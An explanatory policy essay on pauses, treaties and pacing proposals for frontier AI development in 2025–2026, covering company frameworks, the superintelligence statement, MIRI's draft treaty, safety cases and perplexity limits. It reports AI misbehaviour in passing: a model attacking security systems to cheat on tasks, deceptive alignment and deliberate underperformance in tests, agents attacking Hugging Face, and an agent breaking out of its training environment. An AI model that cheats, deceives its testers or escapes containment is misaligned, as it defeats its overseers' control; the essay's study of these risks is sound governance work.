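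OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set very hard tasks that a model could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier model tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand, so outsiders could not tell whether 91.5 per cent was enough. Other safeguards, such as software that scans conversations for misuse, were meant to catch what the model did not refuse.

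Astra is the clearest case of a safety framework slowing the training of a frontier model. Read strictly, the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt all further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but the company continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI also wrote the new requirements during the pause and then judged that it had met them, much as the US health department did with gain-of-function research in 2017.

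OpenAI is still rewriting the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would put the burden of proof on the developer for each run, even if no test had revealed danger. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and has not yet made the idea a rule.

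### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

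In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet his company, Anthropic, has announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model that works like a small conditional moratorium. Anthropic may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and the company itself decides what progress would be satisfactory.

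Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its general promise to do so. The pause supports its claim that it can be cautious without a binding rule. But because it had dropped the promise, it could also have started training in November as planned without breaking its policy.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7 per cent after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A longer pause that let a rival overtake the company would test investors' patience more. Anthropic had not won over its critics either. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

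### Easier to revise than the pledges of 2020

In 2020, Microsoft pledged not to sell facial recognition to police until Congress passed a law governing its use, so the company could not make those sales without a law unless it openly abandoned its promise. An AI developer that pauses training can resume without revising its framework once the developer itself decides that its safeguards are sufficient.

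A company can also easily change the wording of its promise. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There were good reasons for many of the revisions, since the early thresholds described abilities that nobody had yet seen in a model. Anthropic also publishes every version with the changes marked.

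Companies could rewrite their 2020 facial recognition pledges just as freely, but they had less to gain from weakening them. A long training pause would hold back Anthropic's or OpenAI's main product while competitors improved theirs.

The law does little to stop companies from changing these promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they may change it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal duties such as those under the EU AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks.

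## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the proof it asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must be "strong public buy-in". No company could lift this prohibition alone, unlike the promises to pause that AI companies wrote, revised and judged themselves.

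These are minimum conditions, because the words "not lifted before" would allow the prohibition to continue after both had been met. The institute did not say who would decide whether they had been met, and it set no expiry date for the prohibition.

The first condition also requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is harder to establish than that somebody could. The condition would not be met if one laboratory had a safe method but its rivals could ignore it. Scientists would therefore have to judge regulation, security and competition as well as the technology.

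### Who signed and what the polls found

By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Hardin names as signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The signatures show broad support but cannot show a scientific consensus, because the statement gave scientists no way to record disagreement.

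Alongside the statement, the institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

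The institute reported that 64 per cent agreed with its position, but only about 34 per cent chose the position in the statement, which would allow superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The other 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop it.

The institute also reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5 per cent supported "the status quo", but those respondents had chosen development "as quickly as possible". About another 11 per cent wanted development to go through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but his figure includes that 11 per cent and people with no clear view.

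Later polls found similar unease, but support for a stop depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. Some 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The survey also asked about a temporary ban on all systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

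Polls from autumn 2026 fit this pattern. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards.

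Majorities still opposed superintelligence when asked about it specifically. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill that would combine a pause with a ban on superintelligence.

### What would count as scientific consensus

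The simplest way to measure consensus is a survey, but the result would depend on the level of agreement required. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Suppose the same share opposed lifting the prohibition. They would lose under a simple majority rule but could block the decision under the whaling commission's three-quarters rule.

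The organisers would also have to decide who counts as a scientist. Company researchers know frontier models best but have a financial interest in resuming development. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52 per cent of people working in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed, though they made up a small part of the sample. Finke suggests surveying experts in the United States and China but expects that a survey now would produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority".

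Governments could instead appoint a council to weigh the evidence. Finke describes two possible tasks for it. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years or so, with and without limits on AI. Or it could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Solutions are easier to check than estimates, but the council could approve every one and still miss a danger that wasn't on the list.

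The council's voting rule matters too. If the vote must be unanimous, one member can keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, whereas under majority rule a company needs to persuade only just over half the members to lift it. Finke expects developers to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose, while others may try to keep the limits even after development has become safe.

### Whose buy-in?

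"Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and these could produce different results. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, changing the alternative offered shifted support for the same ban by 42 percentage points. A government that wanted to resume development could choose a question likely to get the answer it wanted.

Companies could also try to create the buy-in they need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers colleagues there saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most kinds of mental work.

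The statement does not specify which countries' publics must agree, although a superintelligence built in one country could affect every other. If every country had to agree, a single government could block the decision for reasons unrelated to safety. If only the American and Chinese publics had to agree, most of the people at risk would have no say.

National attitudes differ too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, while concern in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Those figures are about AI in general, and Finke notes that most countries have little data on whether people would support limits on its development.

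### Is it a ban in other words?

Journalists mostly called the proposal a ban, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium in its newsletter. Critics thought the conditions made little difference to what the signatories were asking for.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, recounts the dispute over it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that only a global body could stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such a body would be dangerously powerful. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence forever, but he objected to waiting "until proven safe" because he did not see how existing research could continue under that rule. Sriram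 Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

As Ball pointed out, researchers may need to experiment on systems close to superintelligence to learn how to control them, and a strict prohibition could stop those experiments. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Recombinant DNA research had not met them when scientists resumed it in the 1970s.

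Supporters replied that a statement of principle can come before a detailed policy. Tegmark pointed out that people called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to implement. Kokotajlo assumed the drafters had included the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Stuart Russell described the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures", which makes it sound more like licensing than a ban.

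Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, so the prohibition could become a permanent ban if the council deciding whether to lift it insisted on proof. He would accept reducing the risk to a very low level, and a council that shared his view could eventually lift the prohibition.

Signatories could also disagree about what to stop now. Mowshowitz thinks a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for several years if superintelligence is as distant as many critics believe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, want to cap training at a level that companies have already passed.

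### What MIRI's draft treaty would limit

Treaty drafters have tried to turn the demand into rules that inspectors can enforce. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at a global moratorium. The most detailed recent draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a shorter conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present the agreement as one way to implement the October statement.

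The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers can use to train a model. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and monitoring |
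| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows, and training GPT-4 took more than ten times as many. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train a new general-purpose model on anything like that scale.

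To prevent secret training, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so they would need about two years to reach the prohibited level.

Because better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and more powerful general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research but see no alternative.

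*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the burden of proof on any developer that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission. The treaty's members would presume that the developer is trying to create superintelligence.

### Who could lift MIRI's halt

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would form an executive council that decides by consensus. A technical body would update the limits, but either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but only for 30 days without the council's approval (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The treaty would have no expiry date, and its members would review it every three years.

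This makes clear who can lift the halt, which the October statement does not. But it also lets one government keep the halt in place for any reason, including to stop the other from regaining its lead. Other members could propose amendments and attend the reviews, but could vote on the changes only if they joined the council. The articles require no poll, referendum or other evidence of public buy-in.

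The draft's articles don't set conditions for lifting the halt either. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their paper, including a field of alignment research with years of successful results, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. They think the halt could last for decades.

Treaties don't normally specify what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Finke examined agreements on subjects including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change, and found none that did. They mainly had rules for individual countries that wanted to leave.

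A country could leave MIRI's treaty with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months' notice for a similar agreement, because a country outside it might build a frontier data centre that quickly and signatories would want time to respond. A short notice period protects signatories from being overtaken but gives those that remain less time to prevent a race.

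MIRI's draft treaty would let members use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. That supports Ball's worry about concentrated power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

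### How a safety case works

If a council were to lift a halt on technical grounds, developers would need a way to present their evidence. Engineers in other industries do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines these as clear, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe in a given context". The paper criticises how AI developers have understood the method and draws on established safety engineering to improve it. Its worked example covers two dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals.

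A safety case for a new model could proceed as follows:

1. The developer describes the model, who will use it and what it will have access to. A model sealed inside a laboratory needs a different argument from one that can browse the internet.
2. The developer lists the ways the model could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
3. For each danger, the developer breaks the general claim of safety into smaller claims. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but filters would block the dangerous answers.
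4. The developer supports each claim with evidence, such as tests by biologists and attempts to defeat the filters.
5. Reviewers look for gaps. They might ask whether the model performed badly on purpose, or whether a thief could copy it and remove the filters.
6. Someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, ideally an independent body using a limit set in advance.
7. The developer updates the case when it changes the model, gives it new tools or learns of a new attack.

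The method makes it easier to see which claims lack support, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Finke describes a test of how well a model's safeguards resist attack. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on it, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

Deceptive alignment is harder to test because good behaviour is weak evidence against it. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive. A trustworthy model would pass their tests 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one that recognised the tests would pass 95 per cent. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls only to about 9.6 per cent. Reviewers need tests that a deceptive model would probably fail, or a way to examine its internal workings.

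Running many tests would not solve this problem. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But that applies only if the trials resemble real use, and researchers cannot safely give a model many real opportunities to seize power and count how often it does.

### Looking inside a model

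In one of two approaches Finke describes for examining a model directly, researchers hope to extract the algorithms the model has learned and prove mathematically that they meet a set of safety requirements. Such a proof could rule out harmful output or put an upper limit on its probability, but many developers consider the goal out of reach.

The other approach is to list every concept, or "feature", that the model uses in its computation and work out when each one arises. If the full list explained the model's output, reviewers could look for signs of deception instead of relying on the model's good behaviour. Most researchers in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, take this approach. But in July 2026 Finke knew of no agreed, precise version that could serve as a condition for lifting the prohibition.

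Researchers can sometimes identify features linked to particular inputs or outputs. But according to Scher and colleagues, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike those in its training.

AI systems might do much of the missing research, as Carlsmith hopes. Scher and colleagues consider that a gamble. The first systems able to help might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. Developers would also need good evidence that they could trust the systems' work, and they lack that kind of evidence now.

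A council deciding about superintelligence would also have to use tests of weaker systems to infer how a much more capable one would behave. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

### Laws and technical demonstrations compared

Most of the UN's 2021 conditions for facial recognition were legal and procedural safeguards, while the first condition for superintelligence depends mainly on technical evidence. The two kinds of condition have different weaknesses.

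| | Legal-procedural safeguard | Technical safety demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A licensing law and an independent regulator | Test results and a safety case |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can read the law and see whether the regulator has staff and money | Specialists with access to the system |
| How it can be met while the danger remains | The law is weak or nobody enforces it | The tests miss the conditions in which the system fails |
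| How it can block a safe system | Legislators never pass the law | Experts never accept the evidence |
| When it needs renewing | When legislators change the law or enforcement weakens | When developers change the system or its use |
| What it leaves open | Whether the system behaves as intended | Who may use the system, and for what |

A parliament could create a regulator for superintelligence within a year. If that were the condition for lifting the prohibition, everyone could see that it had been met, even if nobody knew how to control the system. A fine would not deter a superintelligence acting against its operators. Laws work better for facial recognition because much of the harm comes from what police do with it, and a law can restrict where police point cameras and specify when they need a judge's approval.

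A technical demonstration addresses that danger directly but leaves political questions open. The word "controllably" does not specify who should be in control. A superintelligence that obeyed one company or government would be controllable and could give its owner enormous power over everyone else. Accurate facial recognition raises a similar problem when a government uses it to track critics. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may also want to require progress on concentrated power and unemployment before lifting a halt.

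The two kinds of condition also depend on each other. Without a reliable test, a regulator can check a developer's paperwork but not whether its model is safe. A good test achieves little if no law gives inspectors access to the model or lets them stop a developer that fails. The October statement implicitly requires both, since scientists could hardly agree that development "will be done safely" while companies were free to ignore the safe method.

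The law would also have to set the pass mark before developers submitted their evidence. Otherwise a company that had spent billions on a model could argue for whatever standard the model met. Legislators might have no chance to correct a mark for superintelligence that proved too lenient. With facial recognition, the same mistake would lead to wrongful stops and arrests, but police could switch the system off while legislators raised the standard.

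## Proposals of 2026 to slow the frontier without stopping it

By 2026 many of the people asking for restraint were building frontier models themselves. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to slow automated AI development deliberately. They asked for much less than the prohibition on superintelligence that campaigners had called for nine months earlier. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees wanted the option to slow down to exist, but did not want anyone to stop or slow down yet.

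The signatories were worried about automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement.

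Because the employees asked only for tools, they did not have to agree on when to use them, how much to slow down or who would decide. That probably made it easier to collect so many signatures.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

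He gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, he feared that a group of AI agents as badly aligned as those that had attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

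1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, from a body such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how models are trained.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
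3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for regulators that can issue orders, and he did not list stopping a training run among the evaluators' tasks. Competition law is an obstacle to coordination among democracies because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that companies would need government support for some of this coordination.

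### Why he wanted more time in 2026 but not in 2023

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

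This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but the organisers of the 2023 letter also wanted auditors, new regulators and a system for tracking computing power. People could have started building those without a dangerous model to study. Three years later, the employees who signed the July statement, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow down.

### Rivals agree and governments divide

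Martin, a former US Treasury official, reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours of his essay. Agreeing required little of them, since none had to slow down first. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell that week.

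Martin attributes the preference for pacing over a pause to fatalism in the industry. If someone is bound to invent a technology eventually, an indefinite pause looks impractical, and the best anyone can do is slow development somewhat while safeguards catch up.

The UN General Assembly opened about a week later, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises what leaders said there. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September and called for common standards for testing models.

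Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to go further at once. He asked for licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Under his plan, governments would also bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. A government with a large market could do this without a treaty, much as the United States used access to its fish market against the driftnet fleets.

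Trump preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September he and six of them signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

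### What companies had done by December

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that the White House accord advocates similar steps for the whole industry. The wider coordination he wanted has barely started, and the companies have not agreed on a joint limit to the rate of progress. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could help in an emergency but does not slow development.

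Individual companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model on 30 November, he also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

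Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law covering all frontier companies (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). The 14-day rule expires without any condition for lifting it, so Anthropic may put the model to work on the fifteenth day even if nobody has found it safe.

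Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer of 14 days hopelessly small. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

Häggström assumes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI will need six more generations of Claude models to reach the most dangerous levels, an assumption he considers optimistic. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days in total. The proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

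### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a limit on capability instead of a waiting period. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) gave OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text and argued that developers should use this measure for shared safety standards. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the proposal in a broader plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

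A language model processes text as small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers test it on new text and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log *p*, and the perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in three, the perplexity falls to 3. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability sets a minimum perplexity.

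Developers usually take this measurement after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues for perplexity on the grounds that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Under Altman and Brockman's plan, developers would agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities. They could pass each threshold only by showing adequate safeguards, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The plan is a series of conditional moratoria, each covering only models beyond the current threshold. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check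 compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

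A limit on loss doesn't account for what models learn after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports examples that measure capability with a combined score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could also evade the limit by changing their training in ways that raise a model's perplexity with little effect on its capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they would have to inspect a company's training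 methods and data to catch subtler ones.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the objection that loss misses too much progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the limit might have blocked GPT-4.5 but would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. During those years, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may distort the comparison.

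Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a limit would slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other methods, so the slowdown could be smaller.

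Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They expect companies to accumulate better pretraining methods that they are not allowed to use and that someone could steal, so they would limit research into such methods too. But they think even an incomplete standard would gain time and could improve with use, if a reasonable third party applied it.

### The measure affects who can lift the limit

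Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Different people can observe each of these, so the choice of what to track, which looks technical, also affects who can judge.

| Measure | Who can check it | Consequence for lifting a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity after pretraining | The developer, or auditors who can see its unreleased model and data | Outsiders depend on the developer for access |
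| Capability after all training | Any tester with access to the finished model | An outside body could decide, but only once the model exists |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Those who run or test the monitors, mostly inside the company | The company judges its own safeguards unless others test them |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Staff and embedded evaluators | The decision rests on internal records |
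| Days since training ended | Anyone who knows the date | Nobody has to decide |

Altman and Brockman's plan needs one measurement to show that a model has reached a threshold and another to show that the safeguards are good enough to go beyond it. Perplexity can only provide the first. Suppose developers agree not to go below a perplexity of 3, and one of them wants to train a model it expects to reach 2.8. It reports that its monitors caught 95 per cent of the misbehaviour that testers planted. Everyone may accept both numbers and still disagree on whether 95 per cent is enough, so whoever sets the required detection rate decides whether the limit is lifted.

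Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. If each company decided for itself whether it had reached the milestone, it could lift its own limits, as it can under its safety framework. An outside judge would need the inside access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators. The two companies' plans are therefore more compatible than their argument about perplexity suggests.

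### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Amodei said that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would have made this difficult. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

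A judge is more independent than a company's board or a minister who wants the technology, but Anthropic's draft put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to rely largely on evidence held by the developer. The developer could proceed until a court found the model dangerous, whereas under a conditional moratorium it would have to wait until someone found the model safe. The word "imminent" makes the government's case even harder to prove, since a model's dangers may become clear only after people have used it for months.

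Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He called them an early outline.

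Other members of Congress want stricter rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would combine a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Like the facial recognition moratorium bill, each will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

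### Halting data centres until safeguards are law

Sanders has also tried to restrict the data centres where companies train and run their models. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on new data centres, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress had enacted safeguards. The condition for lifting the moratorium in the bill is legal, and Congress would have the authority to lift it.

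The bill has little chance while Trump is president. He backed more data centres on the day he announced the accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Local governments have had more success. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year pause on new data centres in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project. Local pauses usually concern water, electricity, noise and land, and a council can lift them by writing planning rules that don't address how AI behaves.

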